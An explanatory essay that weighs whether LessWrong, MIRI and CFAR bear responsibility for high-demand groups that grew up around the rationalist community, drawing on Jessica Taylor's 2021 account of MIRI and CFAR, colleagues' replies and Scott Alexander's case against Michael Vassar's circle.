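# Is the rationalist and AI safety mainstream responsible for the high-demand groups that grew out of it?

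## Which groups are meant, and who is being asked to answer for them?

The rationalist community is a loose network of people, online and in the San Francisco Bay Area, who want to reason better and worry far more than most people that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. It formed in the late 2000s around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher. Over the next decade, several small groups grew up in or beside it and took over much of their members' lives. Some former members describe lasting harm, and prosecutors and the press connect one group with six violent deaths between 2022 and 2025. Members, ex-members and journalists have argued for years about how much of this the community's institutions and leading figures are responsible for.

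### The community and its institutions

Yudkowsky wrote the founding text, a long series of essays called the Sequences, between 2006 and 2009. In them he teaches readers to hold beliefs as probabilities, revise them as evidence comes in, and watch for the systematic errors that psychologists call cognitive biases. Rationalists use "rationality" to mean both believing what is true and acting so as to get what one wants. The second meaning matters here because it makes the community a self-improvement project as well as a place to talk.

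In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, the forum where most of the community's discussion happens. From 2010 to 2015 he also published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction with a scientifically minded Harry. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through it. The community is also close-knit offline. Many members share group houses, and many date one another.

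Two Berkeley nonprofits are at its centre. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, with Yudkowsky among its founders. For most of its history it worked on the theory of how to make a very capable AI safe. By 2023 or 2024 its leaders had concluded that further AI development would by default end in human extinction, and they turned to policy work and public argument. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) split off from MIRI in 2012. Its staff, led by co-founder Anna Salamon, run workshops on forming accurate beliefs, handling disagreement and getting things done. Rationalists at CFAR and elsewhere also practise "debugging", a conversation in which one person helps another find and remove a mental obstacle.

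The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that took its name in 2011 and whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many effective altruists and most prominent rationalists rank the risk from AI among the most important causes. Someone in Berkeley in 2016 could easily read LessWrong, attend a CFAR workshop, look for work in AI safety and donate to effective-altruist charities without formally joining anything.

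That informality makes it hard to say who should answer for the groups. Nobody can resign on the rationalist community's behalf or expel someone from all of it. But specific people do run its institutions. CFAR's staff decide who comes to its events, and LessWrong's moderators decide who posts there. Here, "the mainstream" means LessWrong, MIRI and CFAR, and the people who lead or speak for them. It includes Yudkowsky, Salamon and Scott Alexander, whose blog, first Slate Star Codex and now Astral Codex Ten, is the community's other main gathering place. Companies, universities and government institutes also work on AI safety, but the dispute is not about them.

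### Why "high-demand group" and not "cult"

A high-demand group asks for much of its members' time, money, loyalty or inner life, and makes it hard to leave. The term entered this argument in September 2021, when an anonymous LessWrong user, BayAreaHuman (2021), used it in *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* in preference to "cult" because it is more specific. People call all sorts of subcultures cults, so the label establishes little about a group. A reader can check the features of a high-demand group one at a time, such as whether members live where they work, whether they sign secrecy agreements, whether the person who judges their job performance also acts as their therapist, and whether they believe that no other organisation has a chance of saving the world. BayAreaHuman pointed to a checklist from the International Cultic Studies Association for this purpose.

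A second advantage of the term is that it leaves open whether a group did harm. BayAreaHuman thought there could be good reasons to organise a group in some of these ways, and knew some former members of Leverage who felt severely damaged and others who considered it deeply worthwhile. Benton House, the community's first group house, recruited talented young people for a cause they considered world-saving. People who lived there said they learned to drive, got programming jobs and benefited from the experience.

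"High-demand group" is not a neutral label, though. A defender of Leverage complained that setting a list of off-putting facts beside a checklist lets a writer insinuate "cult" without having to defend the word. Former employees also disputed some of the facts in the comments under the post. BayAreaHuman, who wrote it, conceded that members reported very different experiences and removed the word "facts" from the title. The label is therefore informative only when there is evidence that the particular group has the features on the checklist.

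### The offshoots

**Leverage Research** was a research organisation under Geoff Anders that studied psychology and society, largely by experimenting on its own members. The period in dispute runs from 2011 to 2019, and by one informal estimate about 45 people were involved. It was close to the community at first. *Updates from Leverage Research* (2021), by its spokesperson Hesketh-Rowe, records that Leverage hosted a large LessWrong meetup in Brooklyn in 2012, supplied volunteer instructors for CFAR's workshops for more than a year, and ran the first two Effective Altruism Summits, in 2013 and 2014. Hesketh-Rowe joined only in 2019, so her account of those years is second-hand. By 2021 Leverage had four staff and little contact with rationalists.

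**Black Lotus** was a camp led by Brent Dill at Burning Man, the annual desert festival in Nevada. Its members shared ideas about personal power that drew on a tabletop role-playing game, *Mage: The Ascension*. The number of members is not public, but one remembers managing a construction crew of about a dozen. In 2018 two people accused Dill, who had volunteered and worked for CFAR, of abusing them during relationships with him. CFAR first responded leniently, then banned him from its events after an outcry. He did not answer reporters' requests for comment.

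**The Zizians** are the associates of Ziz LaSota, a computer engineer and blogger who moved to the Bay Area in 2016 hoping to work on AI safety. Outsiders coined the name, and the people it refers to do not regard themselves as a group or LaSota as its leader. The journalist Max Read's newsletter account from early 2025 connects about a dozen people with LaSota, including two who died by suicide (Read, 2025). The six violent deaths are those of a landlord, a married couple, a Border Patrol agent and two of LaSota's associates. Several associates face murder charges. LaSota will represent herself against a federal gun charge in Maryland, according to Fenton (2026).

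**Vassar's circle** may not be a group. Michael Vassar once headed the Singularity Institute and later became a critic of its successor, MIRI. In 2021 Scott Alexander wrote that a set of people had formed around him, "informally dubbed 'the Vassarites'", and that Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, had belonged to it. Taylor disputed his account, as Read notes. The circle has no founding date, address or membership list, so its size is unknown. The quarrel was still going in April 2026, when a writer under the name plex published *Evil is bad, actually*, a post accusing Vassar of manipulating people.

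Two of the four groups don't quite fit the word "offshoot". Leverage started a year before CFAR, so it looks more like a peer of the mainstream institutions than an offshoot of them. Anyone who doubts that Vassar's circle exists will resist counting it. Both stay on the list because people arguing about responsibility keep bringing them up.

### Brennan's interviews

Much of what outsiders know about life inside these groups comes from one piece of reporting, Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in August 2025. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with groups on the community's edges, including Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians, and also spoke to people who remembered the community's early days. Brennan counts "perhaps half a dozen" small groups with very strange beliefs, naming these three and leaving others out for privacy.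 Brennan calls the bad cases "dysfunctional" to avoid arguing over definitions.

Brennan is a rationalist and is open about being close to the subject. The interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. These ties helped people who often distrust reporters speak candidly, but they probably also affected who agreed to talk and what Brennan found plausible. Brennan puts some of the blame on the community itself, a judgement that is more credible because an insider has reasons to be lenient.

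The evidence is weakest for the Zizians, the most serious case. Brennan found no former members to interview, and relied on people who knew the group and on Brennan's own acquaintance with the scene. Brennan calls the resulting remarks on the group's inner life "inherently speculative". Former associates do exist, since one of the three people whom police arrested with LaSota at a 2019 protest has since told an interviewer that they broke off contact in 2022. The testimony on Leverage and Black Lotus is first-hand, though it concerns events that were by then at least six years old.

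Brennan's ten interviews can show how a group worked from the inside. They also support comparisons within the community, and Brennan usefully compares Benton House with the groups that went wrong, and Leverage's calmer teams with its worst. But the interviews can't show how often rationalist groups go wrong, because Brennan did not count the ordinary group houses and projects where nothing serious happened. Brennan also did not study a comparable scene elsewhere. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about, and the interviews can't rule that out. Outsiders also can't check the figure of half a dozen groups while some of them remain unnamed.

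### Two claims about responsibility

Read makes the bluntest case against the mainstream, arguing that the whole rationalist programme "effectively generates potential cult subjects". He starts from LessWrong's own description of who will feel at home there, someone who is curious, wants to improve, changes their mind when an argument is good, and is not afraid of weird conclusions. Each trait is a virtue by itself, but he argues that together they describe a person who feels inadequate, wants company, and has given up the ordinary right to dismiss an argument because it sounds crazy. Such a person has little protection against a persuasive leader with a strange theory.

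The strongest version of the claim concerns features of the community as well as a personality type. The community is open to people as well as arguments, so a manipulative newcomer can find an audience. Its members believe that humanity's survival may depend on what a few of them do, which can make losing a night's sleep or a friendship outside the group seem like a small sacrifice. They also experiment on their own minds with techniques that can be used on others. Every offshoot drew on these features. According to this argument, one such group might be bad luck, but a series of them from one fairly small community needs an explanation, and the features they shared are the obvious place to look.

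Read wrote his piece in about a week, from forums and blog posts, and based his account of the rationalist character on his interpretation of a welcome page. He shows that the mainstream attracts people who could be vulnerable, but not that it made them vulnerable or that they come to harm more often there than they would have elsewhere. Brennan's interviews provide some of the missing evidence, since several interviewees said independently that the Sequences contain the raw material for a cult. Brennan adds that Yudkowsky has shown little interest in leading one.

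The opposing claim is that the offshoots are defectors, and that the mainstream can't be responsible for people whose defining act was to turn against it. LaSota and three associates barricaded a CFAR reunion in November 2019, and her writings accuse MIRI's leaders of serious crimes. CFAR had already stopped inviting her, and other rationalists put up a website warning people away from her. Vassar's circle, in Alexander's telling, taught people to distrust MIRI and CFAR in particular. Leverage drifted away from the community and in 2021 announced that it would publicly dissociate itself. Defenders can add that the offshoots came up with the harmful doctrines themselves. Yudkowsky never taught LaSota's belief that the two halves of a brain can differ in moral character, and CFAR did not teach its students to fight off demons, as some at Leverage came to do.

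This defence is strongest for the Zizians, who were openly hostile to the mainstream well before the first killing. It is weaker for Leverage, because the break was gradual and followed years of cooperation. It hardly works for Black Lotus, because Dill had not broken with the mainstream, and when earlier complaints about him reached CFAR, the committee that looked into them called him an ally.

The two claims are also less opposed than they sound. A person can leave an institution in anger and still keep its ideas, and LaSota's reasoning about when to fight back starts from a decision theory that Yudkowsky devised. A group can also recruit entirely from one community and still be cruel because of a leader who would have found followers anywhere. The disagreement is about whether what the members took from the mainstream caused the harm, and neither their origins nor their angry departure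 settles that.

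## What did Jessica Taylor report about MIRI and CFAR in 2021, and did colleagues agree?

In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage, published an account of the harm she says the group did to her. Aella, a writer well known among rationalists, responded that the established community had excellent norms against this kind of harm, and that trouble typically came from isolated splinter groups with a strong leader. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, thought this was definitely false. She wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR, at about the same time.

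Taylor's claim matters because people usually defend the mainstream by saying that the harmful groups rejected it. If life inside the mainstream institutions was much the same as in those groups, rejecting the mainstream can't be what went wrong. Several people who had worked at MIRI and CFAR replied under her post, some at great length, so readers can check much of her account against her colleagues' memories.

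### Taylor's breakdown and the other crises

Taylor had a master's degree from Stanford and a job offer from Google, but she took a lower-paid job at MIRI because she thought the problem it was working on was more important. She found the research fun, at least for a time, and thinks she did some of her best work there. She left in June 2017.

That autumn she took a psychedelic to try to fix several deep mental problems at once, then went three nights without sleep. She came to believe that she was intrinsically evil, that she had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers, and that she was living in a hell she had created. She lay still for days because she was afraid that moving would hurt someone. Friends tried to look after her at home for about a week. She then spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two weeks in a halfway house, and was severely depressed for months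 afterward.

Taylor counts at least three other people in the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR who ended up in psychiatric institutions. At least one had worked at MIRI for a significant time, and at least one had worked with it for a shorter time. Another man became very paranoid, attacked a mental health worker, hijacked her car and went to jail. He worked for neither organisation but had attended several CFAR events, including a fairly exclusive one about AI. Taylor also mentions two suicides, which she connects with the group around LaSota.

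Her colleagues gave different counts of psychotic episodes. PhoenixFriend, a pseudonymous commenter who evidently knew CFAR from the inside, wrote that at least four people who had worked in some capacity with the two organisations had had psychotic episodes. Duncan Sabien, who worked full-time at CFAR from October 2015 to October 2018, could not think of anyone he had worked with for more than twenty hours who fitted that description. Eli Tyre, at CFAR from 2016 to 2020, knew of no staff member who had had a psychotic episode during or after the job. Salamon remembered an early, peripheral staff member who left CFAR for a mental institution. She thought workplace stress had definitely contributed and CFAR's debugging plausibly had, along with a condition the person had not told CFAR about.

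These statements can all be true. CFAR used five or ten volunteers at a time, month after month, so "worked in some capacity" covers far more people than the ten or eleven it employed at its largest. The counts may also overlap. Zack Davis, a friend of Taylor's, wrote in the comments on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that one of the breaks under discussion was probably his own, from February 2017. Understandably, nobody has published a list of names, so outsiders can't work out the total number of cases.

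Everyone seems to accept that there was a cluster of crises, but Taylor herself says that the cases are hard to attribute to the organisations. It was clear who belonged to Leverage, whereas CFAR held events with shifting guest lists, and its conversations included people who worked for no particular organisation.

### From a blog post to the end of the world

Taylor says the atmosphere changed in early 2017. At an AI conference at Asilomar, California, another attendee told her that a "short timelines bug" was going around. Timelines are estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed human ability, and a prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that this would happen in five to fifteen years. The leaders of MIRI and CFAR shortened their timelines too.

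By her account, MIRI then became very secretive. It told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because the question would force anyone with a secret project to admit to having one. Instead, they were to describe their work to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch.

Taylor disagreed with the leaders about timelines and wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. People discouraged her. A real conversation among rationalists about the question, they argued, would bring AI sooner and make it more dangerous. One person in the community told her that if she thought human-level AI was a long way off, she must think she was better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky. (She has since added that Yudkowsky would strongly object to this way of arguing.)

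Taylor's causal argument starts from that blog post. For over a year, people she respected had encouraged her to think seriously about the possibility that publishing a forecast could help destroy the world. Writing a forecast looks harmless, and the supposed damage would come through its influence on other people, which the writer can't see. If a blog post can do such damage, so might a conversation, or even a private thought that changes how she treats the people around her. Taylor asks whether anyone should be surprised that, during her psychosis, she believed she could destroy everything through subtle mental movements that manipulated people.

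In December 2021, Taylor published a follow-up. *Occupational Infohazards* describes more of the chain of events. An infohazard is information that does harm when it spreads. Part of her job at MIRI was to think about AI strategy, including scenarios where an AI tortures astronomical numbers of people, which her colleagues thought unlikely. If this could happen, it seemed useful to imagine being the person who caused it, so as to avoid becoming that person.

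The secrecy policy also made Taylor worry about her own motives. Withholding information from researchers makes more sense if they might have bad motives than if they have good ones, so she spent a great deal of time asking whether hers were bad. She thinks the main problem was having frightening ideas and being unable to talk about them, rather than the ideas themselves.

This explains the content of her delusions better than it explains why she had them. People who become psychotic often build their beliefs out of what is around them, so a MIRI researcher might well have imagined ending the world regardless of what had made her ill. She had also taken a psychedelic and stopped sleeping, and by then she had been out of the job for three or four months. Most people around MIRI and CFAR did not have psychotic breaks, as she says herself.

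A weaker version of the argument is still plausible. Prolonged stress about enormous stakes, with few people to confide in, could easily have made Taylor more vulnerable to the drug and the lost sleep. Her own claim is close to this, since she writes that the conditions did not make a breakdown inevitable and lists other contributing factors.

### Was the secrecy reasonable?

Both sides agree that MIRI had a secrecy policy. One commenter pointed out that employees of some government agencies and military contractors have similar rules, and can't mention classified work to anyone who lacks a valid need to know. This is a fair answer to the friend who told Taylor that keeping people from talking to each other was a standard cult tactic.

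It doesn't answer her main complaint, which is about justification. MIRI made extraordinary claims about its potential impact and asked a lot of its employees and donors based on those claims. According to Taylor, it withheld the information they needed to evaluate the claims, on the grounds that the information was dangerous. She says it also withheld what they needed to judge whether the danger was real, so they could only trust the leaders.

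She has some evidence that the trust was misplaced. In 2020 MIRI announced that it had made limited progress in the research directions it began in 2017, the ones that had most excited its leaders. But keeping the research quiet could still have been sensible in 2017, when they didn't know how it would turn out. Another commenter, who had dealt with MIRI, CFAR and Leverage, thought that at least some of MIRI's leaders had underestimated the serious downsides of secrecy, and that Leverage was drastically more secretive.

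Taylor's strangest fear from this period was that a MIRI executive would assassinate her. In October she called this a paranoid fantasy and a cognitive error, and said she would have bet strongly against it happening. In December she argued that the fear had some basis, citing a rumour that researchers at MIRI's predecessor had once discussed killing AI developers. She heard the rumour through a Google employee, and says she never heard such a discussion herself. This is very thin evidence about MIRI, but it does show how frightened and suspicious some people on the edges of the organisation had become.

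### What Soares remembers differently

Nate Soares, who was Taylor's boss, replied that he was sorry about what had happened to her, valued her research, and believed she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them. But he recognised some of the conversations she described and felt she had misunderstood him.

Soares's main example concerns the plan to save the world. Taylor had written that MIRI had such a plan, as Leverage did, and that Soares often spoke of the need for one. In her version, a narrowly focused AI designs nanotechnology, people use it to make a working copy of a human mind, and a small group that includes the copy takes over the world. Soares answered that something like this had been his best concrete idea, but that he had no great confidence in it. He thought the point of a concrete plan was to help people think, and he wanted every team working on artificial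 general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most of what a human mind can) to have one. He said that by "we" he meant humanity, and he suspected that Taylor had heard "MIRI". Taylor thanked him and added a link to his comment.

They had a harder disagreement in December. Taylor wrote that Soares had told her the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already out there and just had to be put together. He wouldn't say how, because that would be dangerous, but he said she was capable of working it out and encouraged her to do so. She compared this to a machine-learning course in which the final project is a working AGI and nobody may give hints. She concluded that he was asking her to pretend to have dangerous knowledge to gain admission to an inner ring.

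As Soares remembers it, Taylor insisted that AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes, and he couldn't get her to see that such confidence needed evidence. He says he then remarked, in exasperation, on what might be true for all anyone knew, but never thought it likely that the tools already existed or that either of them would come up with a working design. Taylor accepts that this is what he says he meant, and still thinks her reading was reasonable at the time.

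Soares and Taylor also differ over who brought up fates worse than death. Soares recalls mostly responding when others raised the subject. Taylor recalls him raising it and drawing a graph showing worse outcomes from an AI that had learned human values fairly well but not perfectly than from one that had hardly learned them.

Nobody else can settle what Soares and Taylor said to each other in 2017, but their accounts have a lot in common. In both, Soares said alarming things to Taylor, and she took them more literally than he intended. He remembers regular miscommunication of this kind in the period before she left. The secrecy policy must have made it worse, because most people would ask a colleague what their boss had meant, and Taylor had reason to think she shouldn't. If Soares's account is right, he wasn't trying to frighten her, but MIRI's policy still made misunderstandings hard to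 correct. Taylor doesn't accuse him of bad intentions. She writes that she mentions him often because he was her boss, and that he didn't act especially badly compared with others in authority.

### Debugging and deference at CFAR

Taylor worked for MIRI, and much of what she reports about CFAR is hearsay or inference. Her central charge is that senior people "debugged" junior people, pointing out their mental obstacles, but would not have accepted the same treatment in return. She says Salamon, who ran CFAR at the time, did this a lot. A friend of Taylor's complained that Salamon ended up debugging you in every conversation. Taylor had also heard that debugging got mixed up with discussions of staff conflicts, which could end with somebody leaving, so the person being helped was also being judged.

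PhoenixFriend went much further, saying that ordinary staff could hardly avoid debugging by the leaders, while leaders could avoid it easily. CFAR required staff to join in "circling", a group exercise in which people talk openly about what they feel towards one another, and this left juniors exposed in front of their superiors. PhoenixFriend said staff deferred to Salamon's judgement almost automatically, many adopted her short timelines nearly overnight, and people drifted away from family and friends who "could not understand the problems facing the world". PhoenixFriend also described leaders casting colleagues as characters in fairy tales and using the plot to assign blame.

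Tyre said this didn't reflect his experience at all, because he could easily decline to be debugged and had mostly asked for it. He estimated that he and Salamon had a deep conversation of this kind about once every four months, and sometimes he was the one debugging her. He objected to the phrase "rank-and-file" for such a small organisation, where the person in charge changed from project to project. He conceded that early on he had been too willing to defer to her, and had changed direction in big ways at her suggestion without really knowing why.

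Sabien's reply was more mixed. He remembered fewer than five debugging sessions with junior colleagues in three years, and none that he had pushed for. He said his ties with outside friends and family had grown stronger. The fairy-tale story seemed "outright false" to him, though he allowed that it could have happened without his seeing it. He largely agreed with PhoenixFriend about circling. CFAR had brought in several new people and expected existing staff to be as open with them as with old friends. He boycotted the sessions for months, until someone told him that they were part of his job. He added that he might have missed what a junior person felt, because his position had been fairly secure and he was somewhat oblivious socially.

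Salamon gave the most damaging testimony. She could think of at least three people at CFAR who had had a lot of debugging "sort of forced" on them, in ways that in hindsight seemed to her clearly not okay. When a colleague cited that figure in CFAR's defence, she replied that he was understating how many people it had happened to and how bad it sometimes was. She agreed that people deferred to her too much, and said she had caused this by hiding her own opinions while showing people the holes in theirs, until they gave up and adopted hers. Taylor also quotes her as writing, "I hoarded information to have more control of people".

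Salamon rejected some of PhoenixFriend's claims. She denied having spoken of "implanting an engine of desperation" in people, and thought the fairy-tale charge was mostly or almost entirely false. But she also said that she had misused her power, and colleagues who didn't see this happen can't do much to rebut her. The timing also helps reconcile her account with theirs. She thought that forced debugging was worst in CFAR's early years, before Sabien and Tyre arrived, and that most staff experienced little of it.

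The evidence about psychedelics is weaker. PhoenixFriend said that their use was common among CFAR's leaders and spread by imitation. Sabien and Tyre were both surprised to hear this, and Tyre remembered Salamon strongly warning that such drugs were destabilising. Taylor remembers only the first half of a sentence from a friend who taught at CFAR events, to the effect that CFAR couldn't legally recommend a certain drug, "but...".

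There is better evidence for a belief in the group's special importance. Curzi had called such beliefs "rarity narratives". Taylor writes that people around MIRI said they had an advantage over other researchers because they were "actually trying", and that several said humanity would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky. Sabien had encountered this attitude at CFAR and disliked it. He once argued with a colleague who thought Bay Area rationalists held a startling share of the world's capacity to get things done, perhaps one per cent or perhaps ten. Salamon said she had considered MIRI and CFAR part of something rare and important, but never the only thing that mattered.

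Taylor objects that such beliefs made the group insular and pressured people to attempt, or pretend to attempt, more than they could do. She doesn't want people to give up these beliefs altogether, since anyone attempting something very hard has to think that they might be unusual.

### Was it as bad as Leverage, or as bad as Google?

Salamon first responded that the post "speaks for me". This dismayed several colleagues, who thought she was endorsing the comparison with Leverage. One of them had already discussed with her how frequent and oppressive debugging by superiors was at each organization, and says she agreed that CFAR was about ten times better in that respect.

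Pressed on this, Salamon imagined a random secular American or LessWrong reader watching the life of someone on Leverage's psychology team in 2018 and 2019, and the life of a random staff member at MIRI or CFAR. She guessed that the observer would be at least ten times more horrified by Leverage. She also agreed with a colleague that leaders at MIRI and CFAR had not, to their knowledge, slept with subordinates, and that CFAR had tried much less than Leverage to control what staff said about it.

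The tenfold figure is Salamon's guess about how things would look to a stranger, though people have quoted it as if it settled the matter. In the same comment, she guessed that both CFAR, for most of the previous decade, and the average workplace did more than a tenth as much damage to people's basic human capacities as Leverage did at its worst. Another commenter asked how she could know about average workplaces after ten years spent mostly among people close to CFAR. The colleague who had pressed her wrote that Leverage was "an order of magnitude worse", then changed it to "substantially worse". He still thought the original claim was correct on some measures, such as the hours superiors spent debugging subordinates, but found it odd to talk about orders of magnitude without naming a measure. He added that the overall intensity at MIRI might have been similar to Leverage's, because short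 timelines made its work feel so urgent.

Aella, a friend of Curzi's, thought Taylor's comparison cheapened what Curzi had gone through. Aella wrote that Curzi had complained about Leverage treating a psychotic break as an achievement, and Taylor had replied that people around MIRI had psychotic breaks too. Aella's objection to that parallel seems right. But Taylor was making a different charge, that people around MIRI called anyone with strange ideas about mental influence crazy, which left those people to struggle alone. Taylor inferred that Leverage handled such ideas better because she had heard of no hospital stays or jail sentences there. That inference is weak, because former members of Leverage were finding it very hard to speak publicly.

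People who knew MIRI or CFAR from the inside mostly agreed that Leverage was worse. Taylor had said at the start that she didn't want to argue about which was worse, and she often compared them with ordinary companies instead. She rejects the idea that the main problem with Leverage or MIRI was being a "cult", because she thinks normal corporations also do a lot of psychological harm. Her evidence includes *Moral Mazes*, Robert Jackall's sociological study of corporate managers, and a friend who rose high in Google's management and seemed to be in worse shape than Taylor was. She writes that she isn't sad to have chosen MIRI over Google or academia, and asks readers not to look for scapegoats.

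By December her tone had hardened. She wrote that MIRI had "coerced" her into believing she was extremely powerful and dangerous, and she called discouraging contact with outside critics a common cult tactic. She told her critics that either professional workplaces are regularly traumatic, as she believes, or her sample is biased and MIRI was substantially worse than a company like Google.

Blaming the mainstream for the offshoots is difficult whether or not MIRI was worse than an ordinary office. If ordinary offices do this to people too, MIRI's failings can't explain why its surroundings produced Leverage and the Zizians, since most offices produce no such groups. If MIRI was worse, the case against it is stronger, but it depends on a comparison with Google that nobody in the thread had the data to make.

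### What only Taylor could know

Only Taylor can know some of what she reported, such as how the warnings about her blog post felt, or when a professional worry turned into a belief about her own powers. Soares accepted that she was sincere, and none of the colleagues discussed here gave a different account of her inner life at MIRI. But she could be sincere and still be wrong about causes, because even she can't observe what would have happened if she had taken the job at Google, or had stayed at MIRI and never taken a psychedelic.

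Her memory also calls for some caution. She was writing four years later about the months around a psychosis. She went through Curzi's account point by point and says it helped prompt her own recollections. That is a good way to recover forgotten events, but it is likely to favor those that resembled Leverage. One reader, Logan Strohl, complained that many sentences in the post raised questions about who had done what, and that the post seldom answered them. The December follow-up is better in this respect because it names many more people and gives a day-by-day account of the breakdown.

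Most readers had probably reached a verdict before it appeared. Taylor writes that her first post had more than 200 points until Scott Alexander argued in a comment that the crises came from Vassar's circle. By December the post had fallen to 61 points, and his comment had 382.

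## Did the crises come from MIRI and CFAR or from Michael Vassar's circle?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought Taylor had blamed the wrong people. In a comment under *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, he argued that most, and maybe all, of the people who broke down were involved with Vassar's circle or with the Zizians. In his view, MIRI and CFAR mattered mainly because the circle recruited from their social network. If he is right, Taylor's evidence implicates another offshoot, and the mainstream looks more like a victim than the cause of the crises.

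### Alexander's explanation

Alexander wrote that members of the circle, as he understood it, see ordinary society as endlessly corrupt, conformist and traumatising, and think people have to "jailbreak" themselves from it. He took that word from LaSota's account of her conversations with Vassar and didn't know whether Vassar used it. Jailbreaking, he wrote, involved tough conversations, breaking down the self and, at least sometimes, a lot of psychedelic drugs.

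According to Alexander, Vassar held the same view of MIRI and CFAR, which he had once helped to run. He thought they were no worse than other institutions but had wasted a chance to be better. So he tried to jailbreak the people around them by making them paranoid about both organisations and persuading them to take drugs. Alexander thought this caused a lot of borderline psychosis, which the circle mostly counted as a success, and occasionally full psychosis. In those cases, he said, the circle discouraged treatment because it considered psychiatrists especially corrupt.

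Alexander admitted that he didn't have hard evidence for all of this. Some of his case came from Taylor's own post, in which she wrote that psychosis doesn't have to be bad if the people around you are supportive. She cited R. D. Laing, a 1960s psychiatrist who saw madness as a possible route to insight. Alexander recognised the circle's attitude in this and thought it was helping to produce the cases. He also noted that LaSota had started a group opposed to MIRI and CFAR whose members had breakdowns, and that Taylor had tried to start one and had a breakdown herself. He wrote that this was no coincidence, because Vassar had tried to jailbreak both of them.

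Alexander said that Vassar was honest, had been extremely nice to him, and worked with many smart people who had not become psychotic. He did not accuse Vassar of malice. He had banned Vassar from his blog's meetups but saw no need to ostracise the circle, except perhaps from situations full of especially vulnerable people. His main advice was to say no if anyone from the circle offered a lot of drugs and a talk about how corrupt the world is.

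### What was left after he spoke to Vassar

After talking to Vassar, who disagreed with him, Alexander added an update to the comment. They agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017, all in the same broad part of the rationalist social network. That part contained many trans women, many mathematically minded people, and some people whom Vassar had influenced, though Vassar may not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with some ideas that other people then spread. Vassar denied this too and planned to give him a more complete story later.

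Alexander claimed much less in the update than in the comment it corrects. He had first described Vassar as setting out to break down people's trust in everything around them, with drugs to help. In the update, he described ideas that may have started with Vassar and spread from friend to friend, possibly reaching people Vassar hardly knew. He and Vassar were still trying to work out who had problems first and how the problems spread. Without knowing that order, it's hard to tell whether the ideas made people ill or attracted people who were already becoming ill.

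Many readers probably never saw the update. One commenter warned Alexander that people who had already read his comment would miss it unless he flagged it at the top. Votes had swung from Taylor's post to Alexander's comment, and in *Occupational Infohazards* she inferred from this that readers thought he had discredited her.

Taylor is probably right about many of them, but her post had other problems. Aella and several others disliked the comparison with Leverage and were angry that the post drew attention away from Curzi just as people were starting to discuss what had happened to her. Taylor also had plenty of support. At one point a commenter counted 154 votes on her post for a net score of 59, which means many people were voting it up while others voted it down.

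The votes are good evidence of which explanation the community preferred but very poor evidence of what made anyone ill, because readers could vote without knowing any of the people concerned. The community also had an obvious interest in an explanation that shifted blame away from its main institutions. Alexander said openly that it was a silly accusation to go around making, and that he was making it only because it seemed fair to let the community defend itself.

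Yudkowsky wrote that if Alexander's account was true, Taylor had deliberately omitted facts that would have made her story look very different, and that this was more manipulation than he considered acceptable. He could confirm very little of the account from direct observation, but he said it matched things he had heard earlier. Taylor answered that she hadn't thought Vassar's share of the responsibility was large enough to mention. Her post did name him as someone she was working with at the time, who had opinions about the judgement of MIRI's and CFAR's leaders, but readers could not have guessed from it that anyone would blame him for her breakdown.

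### Taylor's rejoinders

In *Occupational Infohazards* Taylor went through Alexander's comment claim by claim. On drugs, she says she was taking psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar. Zack Davis, who had also had a psychotic break, says Vassar recommended cannabis and psilocybin to him, but he always refused because of his history of psychiatric problems. Davis strongly disagrees with Vassar about how risky psychedelics are. Devi Borg, who had also been psychotic and had talked with Vassar a good deal, reports that he encouraged her to take fewer drugs. These three accounts don't suggest a campaign to get people onto psychedelics, though Davis's confirms that Vassar recommended them.

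Alexander had also said that Vassar made people paranoid about MIRI and CFAR. Taylor replies that she already felt people around her were acting harmfully, and that it was a relief to talk about it with Vassar and others. In the October thread she argued more generally that anyone who concludes they were in an abusive group must at some point have worked out how bad it was, and that people nearly always do this with others who encourage them to see it. A researcher losing faith in MIRI would therefore have ended up talking to MIRI's critics whether the damage came from the critics or from MIRI. This is a good argument, and it considerably weakens the parallel between Taylor and LaSota.

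The evidence about treatment is mixed. The friends who looked after Taylor at home were in touch with Vassar when they decided to send her to hospital, a decision she now thinks was reasonable. Davis says Vassar visited him in a psychiatric ward and that he might have been much worse off otherwise. However, another commenter remembered people in the circle bringing up the evils of involuntary commitment for no apparent reason. This commenter thought that by the time someone became psychotic, they had already learned to distrust psychiatry and anyone who might turn to it for help. Taylor reports that Vassar suggested a medication for her sleep that turned out to intensify her psychosis.

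The evidence is mixed on whether the circle treated psychosis as an achievement. Taylor cites a text message from Vassar to Davis which, she says, confirms that Vassar did not see her psychosis that way. Alexander, however, says that when Davis had some more minor troubles in 2019, he emailed members of the circle, accused them of making things worse and asked them to lay off for a while. He says they answered that it is correct to freak out on learning that your entire society is corrupt. The message and the emails can both be genuine, since people could easily welcome milder distress like Davis's as a sign of insight and still be alarmed by a full psychosis like Taylor's.

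Taylor also disputes who was affected. She knows of at least two former MIRI employees who became psychotic in the same few years without talking significantly with Vassar or LaSota. These cases refute Alexander's "maybe all", but not his "most". She adds that most or all of the people in the cluster had also talked a lot with others, such as Anna Salamon, and had read Yudkowsky on how to structure one's mind and Alexander's own fiction about hell. Reading a story is surely a weaker influence than hours of intense conversation, but Salamon's debugging was also intense conversation, so contact with Vassar isn't enough by itself to single him out as the cause.

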